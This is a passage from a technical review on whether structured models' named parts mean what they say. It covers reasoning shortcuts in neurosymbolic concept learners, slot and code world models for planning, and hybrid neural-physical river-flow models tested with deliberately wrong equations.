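The table gives DeepProbLog's concept F1 under several remedies. The digit task is the one with 16 even or odd pairs, and the driving task is BDD-OIA. An entropy penalty pushes the model toward using all concept values about equally often. All figures except those for prototypes come from Marconato and colleagues.

| Remedy | What people must supply | Digits | Driving |
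|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing extra | 0.1% | 39.4% |
| Reconstruction | Nothing extra | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Entropy penalty | Nothing extra | 0.1% | 48.1% |
| Concept labels | Labels for some digits, or for driving concepts | 0.1% | 60.5% |
| Labels and entropy | The same labels | 88.0% | 61.7% |
| Labels, entropy and reconstruction | The same labels | 96.2% | Not tested |
| Prototypes | One image per digit, or 126 driving images | 96% (from 4%) | 16% (from 8%) |

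Surprisingly, labels alone did not improve digit recognition. A model that had learned two of the ten digits would score about 20%, so DeepProbLog must have largely ignored its labels. The researchers chose the training settings that produced the most accurate sums, as is common in this field, which may have favoured settings that gave the labels little weight. A developer who pays for concept labels should therefore choose settings by concept accuracy too.

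The same remedy can also produce different results in different systems. The entropy penalty alone raised the logic tensor network's digit score from 0.3% to 53.9%. Combining labels with the entropy penalty raised it to 98.6%, but the semantic loss method reached only 41.5% with the same combination.

Training on several tasks at once needs no concept labels, but it does need a second set of answers and a well-chosen second task. In a separate digit experiment with three training pairs, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.0% when it learned only sums, 37.6% when it learned only products, and 99.8% when it learned both. Marconato and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, show that asking which digit is larger can remove one shortcut and leave another. They also say that the sums and products of two pairs, 4 and 5 and then 3 and 2, leave only the intended reading, but a network that swaps 4 with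 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Adding another pair that contains a 4, such as 4 and 3, would rule out that swap.

Prototypes use a small number of labels more efficiently. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. They average the lists for a concept's labelled examples to get its prototype, and a new image gets a high probability for the concept if its list is close to the prototype. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 0.04 to 0.96. On Kand-Logic, with one labelled image per concept, it rose from 0.25 to 0.94.

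The researchers also gave an ordinary extractor the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, before the main training. It reached 0.55 on the digits and 0.91 on Kand-Logic, so nearly all the benefit on Kand-Logic came from the labels. The prototype model's Kand-Logic score fell to 0.65 when one concept was left unlabelled and to 0.42 when two were.

On the dashcam images, the gain from prototypes was small and uncertain. The score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but it varied by about 0.15 between runs. The starting score is also far below the 39.4% that Marconato and colleagues reported for DeepProbLog on the same dataset, so the two experiments can't be compared directly. The method needs far fewer labels, since labelling 21 concepts in 126 images takes 2,646 judgements, while labelling the whole training set takes about 338,000. But prototypes work only if images of the same concept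 end up close together, which is much easier with handwritten digits than with obstacles in a busy street.

Where labels are too expensive, a developer can at least try to find out which concepts are unreliable. A method called bears trains several extractors, usually five to ten, and encourages them to find different solutions. In the driving example, one extractor might report a pedestrian as a red light, while another reports a red light as a pedestrian. Their averaged prediction has low confidence in both concepts but high confidence in green lights, which all the extractors recognise. The decision remains correct because each extractor's concepts lead to the right action.

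The 2026 overview reports that bears improved these uncertainty estimates on several tasks, and that asking people to label the most uncertain concepts reduced the number of labels needed. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. It matched or outperformed bears in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data and in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy. Neither method can guarantee a warning, since all the extractors in an ensemble might learn the same wrong meaning.

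The overview also lists which remedies have removed all shortcuts on each kind of task. Several removed them all on digit addition. On the dashcam data, concept labels, prototypes, entropy penalties and a method that infers likely concept labels from the answers all left some shortcuts, and nobody had tested the other remedies.

### Stronger networks and more data

The rsbench results allow a limited test of whether a stronger network narrows the gap between answer and concept scores. On Kand-Logic, CLIP, the stronger network, scored 0.99 on answers and 0.32 on concepts, while the ordinary network scored 0.72 and 0.33, so the gap was wider for CLIP. CLIP's concept scores were also slightly lower on the other two tasks.

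The researchers used the same probe on both networks, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but they warn that the probe itself can add noise. Neither network had a built-in rule, so the test doesn't show how well CLIP would work as the extractor in a system like DeepProbLog. CLIP also dates from 2021, and a current model might separate colours and shapes much better.

More training data can make the concepts worse. Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave DeepProbLog a fixed set of dashcam images with concept labels, then added more and more images labelled only with the correct actions. Its concept score fell sharply as these images became a larger share of the training data, because it could fit them with any concepts that gave the right action. The prototype version's score held up much better because it compares every image, concept-labelled or not, with the concept-labelled examples.

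Language models that write both the concepts and the program can have a similar problem. The 2026 overview describes work by Stein and colleagues (2025), who found that such models sometimes invent concept values that don't match the input but still lead to the right answer. They call these symbol hallucinations. Because the rule isn't fixed in advance, the usual way of counting shortcuts doesn't apply, and a developer has to compare the concept values with the input.

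## Experiments on structured world models

The digit and driving networks learned from one correct answer per image. A structured world model gets more feedback, because every new observation tests its prediction for each object in the scene. Engineers build these models in two main ways. In an object-slot model, one network fills a fixed number of slots, each meant to hold one object, and another predicts how the slots will change. In a code world model, a program written by a person or a language model computes what happens next.

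### From an image to slots to a plan

In *GOLeWM*, Donninelli and Panizon (2026) tested a slot model on four simulated tasks. In one, PushT, a pusher must slide a T-shaped block until the scene matches a goal picture.

The system first turns the current image into a grid of features. Slot attention then divides the grid among four slots. It splits the attention at each location among the slots in shares that add up to 1, so the slots compete for each location. Each slot is a list of numbers that summarizes the locations, weighted by the slot's shares. Those shares also form a mask, which shows a person what part of the image the slot covers.

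A predictor network takes the slots and a proposed action and outputs a change to each slot. It combines information across slots so that the predicted change to the block can depend on the pusher. To plan, the system also turns the goal picture into slots. It runs many random action sequences through the predictor, keeps those whose final slots come closest to the goal's, and samples new sequences near them.

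The networks learn from recorded images and actions, without object labels. If they were trained on prediction alone, the encoder could make every prediction correct by giving every image the same numbers. To prevent this, the researchers also train the model to predict a summary of the whole scene, with a penalty that keeps the summaries spread out.

The table gives the percentage of goals reached. LeWM represents the whole scene as one list of numbers, and DINO-WM predicts a grid of features from a pretrained image network.

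| Task | GOLeWM, planning with slots | GOLeWM, planning with the summary | LeWM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 99.8 | 89.8 | 84.3 | 100.0 |
| Reaching arm | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 79.0 |
| PushT | 96.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 74.0 |
| Moving a cube | 92.0 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 86.0 |
| Average | 92.9 | 83.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |

The two GOLeWM columns make the fairest comparison because both planners use the same trained encoder. Slots made little difference with the arm but helped a lot with the cube. Donninelli and Panizon also argue for the design by saying that object-level predictions make a plan easier to inspect. They cite an earlier paper for this claim, and the success rates are not evidence for or against it.

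An older slot model had a much larger advantage. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, trained it on 100,000 random moves of coloured blocks on a grid, using the loss

H + max(0, 1 − H̃)

H is the distance between the predicted slots and the slots the model computes from the next image. H̃ is the distance between the next image's slots and those of a randomly chosen other scene, so training also pushes the slots of different scenes apart. The model then had to predict ten moves ahead and pick the true outcome from a set of alternatives. It succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a version without separate slots and 6.5% for an ordinary world model trained to reconstruct images.

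On a simulation of three bodies attracting one another, the slot model beat the ordinary one by only 75.5% to 67.9%. A model with a hand-written physics engine scored 25.1%, though the researchers used its recommended settings and did not tune it for the test.

### What a slot holds

This training doesn't require each slot to hold one object, and Kipf and colleagues point out that their model could store the same content in every slot. On the grid, however, each mask picked out one block, and each slot's two numbers tracked that block's position. The predictor receives only these numbers, and it correctly predicted that a block would stay in place when another was in its way, so it was using the positions.

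But the learned grid came out rotated or mirrored at random, so a developer who named the first number `x` and raised it might see the block move up or diagonally. The researchers call these representations interpretable based on plots like these, which are good evidence for coloured blocks but weak evidence for messier scenes. In the video game Pong, which has a ball and two paddles, the model predicted best with a single slot (11.5% at ten steps, against 5.3% with five), although results varied widely between runs. Choosing the number of slots by prediction score would therefore have put the ball and both paddles in the same slot.

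In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether planning depends on having one object per slot. They saved a slot encoder at several stages of its training and built a separate world model for PushT on each version. Planning success rose as the slots separated the objects better (a correlation of 0.96), then levelled off once the separation was good.

A world model can plan well even when its slots don't separate objects cleanly. An older encoder, VideoSAUR, splits objects across slots and mixes them with the background. A world model built on it reached 74.7% of goals, and 85.3% when the researchers added the robot's own position readings and an extra training task. The model with well-separated slots reached 84.7% without either addition.

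The same study tested whether slots help a model cope with change. When the researchers changed the objects' appearance, the slot model did best, DINO-WM, which has no slots, did only moderately worse, and LeWM's performance collapsed. The slot model and DINO-WM both use pretrained image features, which probably explain most of their robustness. Every model failed when an object's shape changed.

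Real video is much harder for slot models than a simulated tabletop. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (Moon, Seong and Heo, 2026) explains that these models usually learn by rebuilding the video's features, and that using every available slot lowers the error, so a car may take up two slots, or a person three. The paper's method starts with two slots and adds more only where the rebuilt features are poor. On a scale where 100 means the slots separate the objects perfectly, it scored 77.6 and 83.7 on two sets of synthetic video but 44.8 on YouTube clips.

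On the YouTube clips, only 30.3% of objects had a slot whose mask matched them, where a match meant that the overlap was at least half of the total area the two covered. At a stricter threshold of 0.7, only 7.3% did. Moon and colleagues report an average of 1.15 objects per matched slot at the stricter threshold. Two objects can't both overlap one mask that closely in the same frame, so the average presumably reflects slots that switch from one object to another during a clip. Their pictures show an earlier method doing this with two people. If a developer labelled such a slot `pedestrian_1` in the first frame, the label would be wrong after the switch.

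### Editing the state of a model

Masks show where a slot's information comes from, and a probe (a simple readout trained afterwards) can show that the slot contains an object's position. Donninelli and Panizon found that positions in PushT were easier to read from their slots than from the other models they compared. Neither test shows whether changing the position in the slot would change the prediction correctly. These slot studies evaluated their models with masks, probes and scores, and did not try such edits.

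Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested edits to the internal state of a model without slots, which stores a scene of two colliding discs in 192 unnamed numbers. They compared the state in ordinary runs with the state in runs where one disc's velocity had changed, and found four directions in the 192 numbers that were enough to make the change. They then edited the state once and let the model predict twelve steps with no further observations. The discs followed the intended new paths, and the procedure met the success standard the researchers had set in advance for newly trained models.

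Edits to a disc's position failed the controls, which compare an edit with random edits and with edits aimed at the wrong target. The researchers had also trained the model on examples of changed velocities, which are absent from most world models' training data. Still, the experiment is a good template for slot models. On the billiard table from earlier, researchers would raise the speed in one ball's slot and check that the ball arrives sooner, that the collision changes accordingly, and that the other balls stay put until the collision.

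### From observations to code to a plan

A person can make this kind of edit to a program by changing a line. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write such a program from an agent's experience. One of their test games was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

The agent receives each scene as a list of objects with names and coordinates. It begins with some random moves and records what happens. GPT-4 receives a sample of these records and writes a Python function that takes a scene and an action and returns the next scene and the reward. The system runs the function on every record and sends any wrong predictions back to GPT-4 so it can correct the function, for up to 50 rounds. A planner then searches for a good sequence of moves by running the function. If the result of a new move contradicts the function's prediction, GPT-4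 starts another round of corrections.

The agent built a working model of Sokoban from its first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn a basic version. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included material about Sokoban, which gave the agent an advantage. But a system that directly prompted GPT-4 for each move solved only 15% of basic levels, so that knowledge alone was not enough to play well.

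In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method to two-player games, including games with hidden cards. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each game's written rules and five recorded matches, and turned every recorded move into a test that Gemini's program had to pass. The planner simulated 1,000 continuations before each move. In nine of ten games, it beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well with Gemini's program as with the game's true code.

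### Readable code and correct code

If someone changes the Sokoban program so that the player can pull boxes, the planner will start pulling boxes. A single program therefore passes the intervention test almost automatically. But neither clear code nor a perfect test score shows whether the player can pull boxes in the real game.

Some of Lehrach and colleagues' programs passed every test from the recorded games but made mistakes in new ones. For a bargaining game, they got 1.7% of new transitions wrong. The method failed on gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure. After 500 calls to the language model, the programs got only 75% of new transitions right (the text of the paper gives 79%). Current language models would probably do better.

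Even a tiny error rate in a world model can make a planner lose more games if the errors fall on positions that decide the outcome. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game with a tie-break rule that decides about half of skilled games but only 2.5% of random ones. A program without the rule predicted every sampled transition correctly and was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. Yet that planner won only 40.4% of games against a planner with the true rules, where an equal player would have won 49.5%.

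The chance that N random games all miss the rule is (1 − 0.025)^N, which is 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. A larger sample makes the omission easier to detect. But when Aguilar Martín showed models from the GPT-5 family many examples of the rule's effects, they did not add the missing rule to the program in any of his set-ups, although they reliably turned written rules into code.

Because the code is readable, someone who knows the game could notice that the program has no tie-break rule, even though it passed every test. They would need to know that the game has such a rule, because no line in the code would look wrong.

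Code can also be clear but deliberately wrong. Tang and colleagues make their agent prefer programs that predict it can reach its goal, because this encourages it to explore. An agent told to open a door with a key may therefore write a program that gives a reward for touching the key, although the game gives none. The agent corrects the program after trying it, but anyone who reads the program before then would learn something false about the game.

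Reasoning shortcuts become a problem again when information is hidden. If players never see each other's cards, even afterwards, the tests can check only whether the program's account of the hidden events reproduces what one player saw. A variable called `opponent_hand` can then pass every test without matching the real hand. In this setting, the bargaining programs' inferences about hidden events passed only 67% of new tests, compared with 100% when the training records included the hidden information. The quality of play hardly changed, so winning was not evidence that the hidden variables were correct.

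### Many small programs with learned weights

A single program becomes hard to write when the world is complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead have a language model write hundreds of small ones. For the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one program might set the player's speed when the left button is down, and another might make the player die on touching a skull. The system converts each program's output into a probability distribution by adding some noise, then combines them:

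p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

Training adjusts each weight θ to fit the observations and deletes programs with very low weights.

The weights can matter as much as the code. Suppose the left button is down and the player is against a wall. A "left button" program gives a probability of 0.9 to moving and 0.1 to standing still, and a "wall" program gives the reverse. If their weights are 1 and 2, the combined probability of standing still is 0.1 × 0.9² / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²), or 90%. If the wall program's weight is 0.5 instead, the probability of moving is 75%, although the code is the same. A person who read both programs but not the weights could not predict what the model would do.

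Duplicates make editing unreliable too. If several programs give the same prediction, only the sum of their weights affects the result, so the data cannot determine how to divide it among them. If ten copies of the wall program have a weight of 0.2 each, deleting one lowers the probability of standing still only from 90% to 85%, whereas deleting a single wall program with a weight of 2 would lower it to 10%. Each line is still readable, but an edit no longer has the effect a reader would expect from the line alone.

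The longer model was more accurate. For Montezuma's Revenge, it had more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100, which a person could read in a few minutes. The short program let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, which the real game does not allow. On random test frames, it predicted the complete next scene correctly 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the longer model.

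The weighted programs also needed little data. The agent reached the game's first key using programs learned from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps. PPO, a standard method that learns to act without a world model, did not reach it in 20 million steps. In Pong, PPO did worse than the code model after 100,000 steps (−21 points against −12.3) but far better after 20 million (17 points). Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that Diamond, an unstructured neural world model, sometimes shows players walking through walls even after training on almost 100 hours of data.

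Researchers have mostly assumed that people can understand these programs. Tang and colleagues call theirs "human-understandable" because programming languages are designed for people to read. Piriyakulkij and colleagues refer to "an interpretable interface" while speculating about future uses, and *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that the approach will lead to interpretable agents. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, makes the more modest point that people can inspect, replay and verify a program separately from the language model that wrote it. None of these statements is based on measuring what readers understood.

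Software engineers often measure the readability of code with another model. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) reports that code from language models is about as readable as human code, according to an automatic score. Such scores can be badly wrong. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a snippet that hides a table of months inside a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible mark, but four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles.

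### Where the symbols come from

A code world model needs someone or something to turn the scene into named objects. WorldCoder receives these objects as input, and Lehrach and colleagues leave games with visual interfaces to future work. PoE-World uses an object detector for Atari games, but the researchers tested only two games because they had to fix the detector's output by hand for each one.

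The detector determines what the names in the code refer to. If it swapped the labels for keys and skulls, a language model could still fit the data by writing a rule that touching a `key` kills the player. A reader would probably notice the odd rule, but could easily miss a swap between two kinds of enemy with similar effects.

*Code World Model* (2026) has a coding agent keep the state of the world in a program, and a learned video model turn that state into images. The program defines whether a door is open, so the system doesn't need a detector that infers this from images and could get it wrong. Someone still has to check that the door in the video matches the program.

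## Field data: river-flow models that combine equations and neural networks

Hydrologists have tested hybrid models on hundreds of real rivers, using decades of daily flow measurements. Some of these tests used deliberately wrong equations. Hydrologists can't measure how much water lies in the soil of a whole river basin, so they can't check that part of a model directly, as researchers can check a code world model against the game it describes.

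### Buckets and a network that resets them

A conceptual river model treats a basin as a few connected stores of water, usually called buckets. Rain fills them, and evaporation and outflow drain them. For a single bucket that holds S millimetres of water, measured as a depth over the whole basin, the equations are

dS/dt = P − E − Q  and  Q = S/k

where P is rainfall, E is evaporation, Q is the flow into the river and k is the number of days that sets how slowly the bucket drains. If k is 20, a bucket of 100 mm releases 5 mm a day. The first equation conserves water, since whatever enters must leave or stay in the bucket. Hydrologists normally fit one value of k to a river's past flows and then keep it fixed.

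In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) had a long short-term memory network (LSTM) choose the parameters instead. This neural network reads the weather one day at a time and carries a memory forward in a list of numbers called its hidden state. LSTMs predict river flow very well on their own, but Feng and colleagues pointed out that these networks can't predict physical variables they weren't trained on. A bucket model has a named store for soil moisture, so it produces a soil moisture value even when trained only on river flow.

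Feng and colleagues also warned that a network with this much freedom might turn the model into little more than another LSTM. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility in *To bucket or not to bucket*. Their hand-written part was the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), which has stores for snow, soil water, fast runoff, shallow underground flow and deep groundwater. Training changes only the LSTM, which outputs eight numbers each day, one for each SHM parameter. A formula scales each number into a range that people chose beforehand, and SHM's equations then calculate the flow.

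They scored predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average flow scores 0. Suppose the flow on three days was 2, 4 and 12 mm. The average is 6, and the squared differences from it add up to 56. Predictions of 3, 4 and 10 have squared errors that add up to 5, so they score 1 − 5/56, or 0.91. Most of the squared error comes from the day with the highest flow, and in general floods affect the score far more than dry spells.

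### Accuracy with the wrong equations

The researchers trained one LSTM and one hybrid on data from 1980 to 1997 for basins in Great Britain, and tested them on 1998 to 2008. They fitted the SHM equations to each basin separately. Over 669 basins, the median score was 0.87 for the LSTM alone, 0.84 for the hybrid and 0.76 for the equations alone.

They then replaced the SHM with two worse models. One was a single bucket with two parameters, for drainage and evaporation. The other, which they called NonSense, sent rain into the deep groundwater first, then up through the shallow underground store and the soil, and finally into the river. They also scored the models on 60 basins that people have altered little and that are large enough for daily data to capture their changes in flow.

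| Hand-written part | Equations alone, 669 basins | With the LSTM, 669 basins | With the LSTM, 60 basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | 0.88 |

When combined with the LSTM, the single bucket slightly outperformed the realistic model. Even the NonSense hybrid did better than the SHM equations alone in 60% of basins.

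In the bucket equation, for example, the network could set k anywhere from 1 to 500 days and change it every day, so it could produce any flow between 0.2 and 100 mm from a bucket holding 100 mm. Unlike the spring's residual, which is added to the equation's output, this network makes its corrections by changing the equation's parameters. All the water still flows through the named stores, so the hybrid passes the path test, but much of its prediction depends on the network.

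But the network could not override the conservation of water. The SHM hybrid scored below zero in 44 basins, while the LSTM alone did so in only 3. In 37 of those 44 basins, the SHM equations alone also did unusually badly, which suggests faulty rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM can learn to correct for a rain gauge that reads too low, but the hybrid can't add the missing water because its equations conserve water.

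### Checking a variable that nobody trained

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues next compared the hybrid's soil store with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a global dataset. The median correlation was 0.86, although the training had used no soil data. They concluded that the network can learn to operate a well-tested set of equations consistently, but they answered "partially" to the question of whether the network's freedom compromises physical interpretability.

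However, the correlation was 0.82 for the single-bucket hybrid and 0.85 for the NonSense hybrid. The researchers explained that soil moisture depends heavily on rainfall and evaporation, which every model received as input. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) later argued that hybrids should not be judged by such correlations alone, because the network may have changed the structure a store was named for.

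The later view fits the numbers better. The correlation of 0.86 is far above zero but barely above the 0.85 reached by a model with its stores in the wrong order. The test was also fairly lenient. ERA5-Land gives simulated soil moisture rather than direct measurements, and the researchers compared the models with the soil depth that gave the highest correlations. Correlation also ignores scale, so a store that always held half the right amount of water could still score 1.

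The soil store in the SHM hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with the soil store in the SHM alone, which is better evidence for the 2024 interpretation. The network evidently changed the timing of that store very little. But the SHM alone also had a correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, so adding the network did not make its soil moisture more realistic.

An LSTM without any equations can also provide soil moisture estimates if someone trains a probe on its hidden state. Lees and colleagues did this in an earlier study and reached a correlation of 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, the probe needs some soil data for training, but checking whether the hybrid's soil store is accurate also requires soil data.

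The parameters raise a further problem. In the SHM, the share of incoming water that passes through the soil is

(s / s_max)^β

where s is the water in the soil, s_max is the most it can hold, and β controls how sharply the outflow rises as the soil fills. Suppose s is 100 mm and β is 2. If s_max is 200 mm, 25% of the water passes through, and if s_max is 125 mm, 64% does. A basin's soil capacity should hardly change from one week to the next, yet in one basin the network raised s_max in dry seasons and lowered it in wet ones. In another, most of the parameters it examined fluctuated rapidly, while the score rose from 0.73 for the equations alone to 0.90. The name "soil capacity" no longer describes a number that the network adjusts to get the flow right.

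### Measuring the network's activity

If the equations were perfect, the best parameters would be constant and the network would have nothing to do. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured how much the network's hidden state varies. They trained hybrids and a plain LSTM with the same number of hidden units, ran each over the test period, and recorded the hidden state every day. With 64 units, each day is a point in a 64-dimensional space. They then estimated the entropy of these points, which is higher when the points are more spread out:

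H = ψ(N) − ψ(m) + log c + (d/N) Σ log ρᵢ

Here N is the number of points, d is the number of hidden units, and ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its m-th nearest neighbour. The constant c is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and ψ is a standard function that behaves much like a logarithm. If two networks have the same N, m and d, their scores differ only in the last term, which depends on the average log distance from each point to its m-th nearest neighbour.

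The researchers compare each hybrid's entropy with that of a plain LSTM. They take lower entropy to mean that the equations made the task easier, and higher entropy to mean that they made it harder. Finally, they plot the parameters and stores over time to see how the network used them.

The researchers had first tried measuring the entropy of the parameters themselves, but an extra parameter that barely varies lowers the total entropy. If it is independent of the others and spread evenly over 1% of its allowed range, it contributes ln 0.01, or about −4.6. A model with a useless parameter would then appear better than the correct model without it.

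The method was tested on artificial rivers whose flow came from one bucket with Q = S^1.2/24, where Q is the flow and S is the water in the bucket. When the hybrid contained this equation, the network kept the parameters almost constant and recovered their true values. When the hybrid contained Q = S/k instead, with an overflow for high water, the network varied k over time. Below the overflow level, the simpler equation matches the true one only if k = 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 when the bucket holds 10 mm of water and 10 when it holds 100 mm. The network changed k in the same direction, lowering it at high flows and raising it at low ones. Both hybrids fitted the flow almost perfectly, but entropy was higher than the plain LSTM's in the hybrid with the wrong equation and lower in the hybrid with the right one.

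In another test, the equation was correct except for an unnecessary threshold, a minimum amount of water that the bucket must hold before any flows out. The network kept this threshold at zero, which reduced the equation to the true one. The researchers could tell from the constant value which part of their model to remove.

### What the network did to real rivers

The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 British basins. The median entropy was −151 for the plain LSTM, −128 for the NonSense hybrid, −113 for the SHM hybrid and −111 for the single-bucket hybrid. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities.) Widening the range of every hidden unit in the plain LSTM by about 80% would raise its median to about that of the SHM hybrid. The SHM hybrid had the lowest entropy of the four in only 8 basins.

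The low entropy of the NonSense hybrid does not mean that rain travels upwards from deep groundwater. In one basin, the researchers found that the network had largely disabled the NonSense structure. It held the level of the groundwater store nearly constant, so the store had little effect on the timing of the flow. It also kept s_max close to s in the soil store, so the share (s/s_max)^β was close to 1 and nearly all the incoming water passed straight through. The remaining model behaved like a single bucket with a delay.

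The SHM hybrid behaved similarly in the same basin. The network barely used the deep groundwater store and sent most of the flow through the fast-runoff store. The hybrid's predicted flow looked much like the ordinary SHM's, so comparing the two curves would not have revealed this. A water manager who trusted the diagram might conclude that groundwater was sustaining the river, when in this model it contributed almost nothing.

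Entropy alone would not have revealed this either. It was higher when the network could vary only β, with the other seven SHM parameters fixed, than when it could vary all eight, although the network could change much less of the model. The researchers interpret high entropy as a sign that the network has to compensate for rigid equations. Low entropy can mean that the equations are right or that they are easy to bypass, and only the plots of parameters and stores can distinguish these cases.

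Blougouras and Jiang (2025), in their review of *When physics gets in the way*, made a similar point about low entropy. They also objected that it may be misleading to ask whether the equations "help" the LSTM, because the network in a hybrid supplies parameters, whereas a plain LSTM predicts the flow itself. They suspected that the results could depend on the network's size and design. The comparison is also clearest when all the models predict equally well, which was true of the artificial rivers but not of all the real ones.

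Despite these limits, the plots support the warning in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored* (Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026) that it is "risky at best" to claim a model is interpretable because its equations were prescribed. Beven (2025) warns in *Chaopeng Shen Commentary* that building an incorrect structure into a hybrid can lead to circular reasoning. If a hydrologist assumes a groundwater store, fits the model and then reports how much water the store holds, the result doesn't test whether the store belongs in the model.

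### Floods larger than any in the training data

The equations might still be useful for predicting conditions outside the training data. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained models for 531 US basins only on years without a flood of the size expected once in five years, then tested them on years with larger floods. They used Feng and colleagues' hybrid design, in which one LSTM sets the parameters of 16 parallel copies of HBV, a widely used bucket model. Only two of the 13 parameters in each copy vary over time.

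The median score was 0.75 for a group of five LSTMs, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. The LSTMs and the hybrid did about equally badly on the largest floods, with typical errors of nearly 60% for floods expected less than once in 50 years.

The two kinds of model failed for different reasons. An LSTM's hidden units can't go beyond −1 and 1, and its prediction is a weighted sum of them, so a trained LSTM has a maximum flow it can predict. Here the maximum was about 84 mm a day, and some real floods exceeded it. The hybrid's buckets have no such limit, and the hybrid had slightly lower errors in the most extreme cases. However, HBV has no fast path from rain to river, and β reached the edge of its permitted range during intense storms. In two Oregon basins, the river carried more water than the recorded rainfall, so a model that conserves water was bound to predict too little. A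 hydrologist who sees that failure at least knows to look for a faulty rain record or a mistake in how the model handles melting snow.

### The case for keeping the equations

Proponents use the term *differentiable modelling* for hybrids whose equations and network are trained together. *Differentiable modelling to unify machine learning and physical models for geosciences* (2023) presents it as a way to combine the physical consistency of equations with the predictive skill of networks, which can't be used alone to answer specific scientific questions. Knoben, Wood and colleagues, including the hydrologist Chaopeng Shen, report that such models predict unseen extreme floods better than an LSTM and still give robust predictions of variables they weren't trained on. The group suggests that conservation of water is part of the reason.

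Shen, who also worked on the original HBV hybrid, disputed the 2025 flood comparison. He objected that his own version of the hybrid did better on extreme floods, that comparing a group of LSTMs with a single hybrid was unfair, and that the test years should come from a separate period. Acuña Espinoza (2024), in *Response to CC1*, replied that one-year gaps between training and test periods prevented information from leaking between them, and that most of the differences were no larger than those between runs with different random starts. He accepted that the two versions of the hybrid seemed to differ on floods expected once in 50 to 100 years. This dispute is about accuracy, and even if the hybrid were clearly more accurate, that would not show that its stores correspond to the quantities they are named after.

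Developers can avoid daily changes in the parameters. In *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, Poudel and Steinschneider (2026) used a simple network that takes a basin's fixed characteristics as input and gives each HBV copy one permanent set of parameters. With 16 copies, the model predicted about as well as the more complex LSTM version. Because the parameters are fixed, the network can't raise the soil capacity in summer and lower it in winter.

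The remaining parameters may still not describe the basin physically. When the researchers replaced the basin characteristics with meaningless values, predictions for other years in the same basins stayed about as good, apparently because the network could use any distinctive set of numbers to identify each basin. Predictions for new basins got worse, but latitude and longitude alone worked about as well for those basins as 30 facts about climate, soil and terrain, so the network may mostly have learned where a basin is.

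In a published review of that paper, Acuña Espinoza asked whether anyone can interpret 16 copies of HBV with 320 parameters and perhaps 48 to 64 stores. The model averages the copies, so one can release too much water and another too little without affecting the prediction. Poudel and Steinschneider agreed that calling the model fully interpretable would oversell it. They defended calling it partly interpretable because it conserves water and its soil moisture and evaporation often correlate with satellite data. It can also help explain a flood to the public, for example by showing that the soil was already wet. The British results suggest testing that explanation against a model with a deliberately wrong structure before relying on it.

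### Nonsense tests for other hybrids

Developers can run the same control on other hybrids by replacing the hand-written part with an implausible one, retraining, and comparing accuracy. If accuracy barely falls, it is no evidence that the original equations or names are right. The experiment with shuffled concept labels applied the same logic to concept bottleneck models.

A nonsense rule for the neurosymbolic car might stop it only when `red_light` and `pedestrian` are both 0. Without concept labels, a flexible extractor could still get every decision right by outputting 0 for both when there was a hazard and 1 for at least one of them otherwise. With accurate concept labels, an extractor that matched the labels would make the wrong decisions. The control should therefore be most informative where the network has the most freedom.

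The river results can't show how often other hybrids fail in this way. The network was unusually free because it could reset eight parameters every day. When it could vary only β, it predicted only slightly better than the fixed equations. Soil moisture is also unusually easy to track from the weather, so a wrong model of another system might fail more clearly when checked against variables it wasn't trained on. The British experiments used LSTMs with 64 hidden units throughout, so they didn't test whether a larger network would bypass more of the stores.

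## A scaling study: language models with a built-in concept layer

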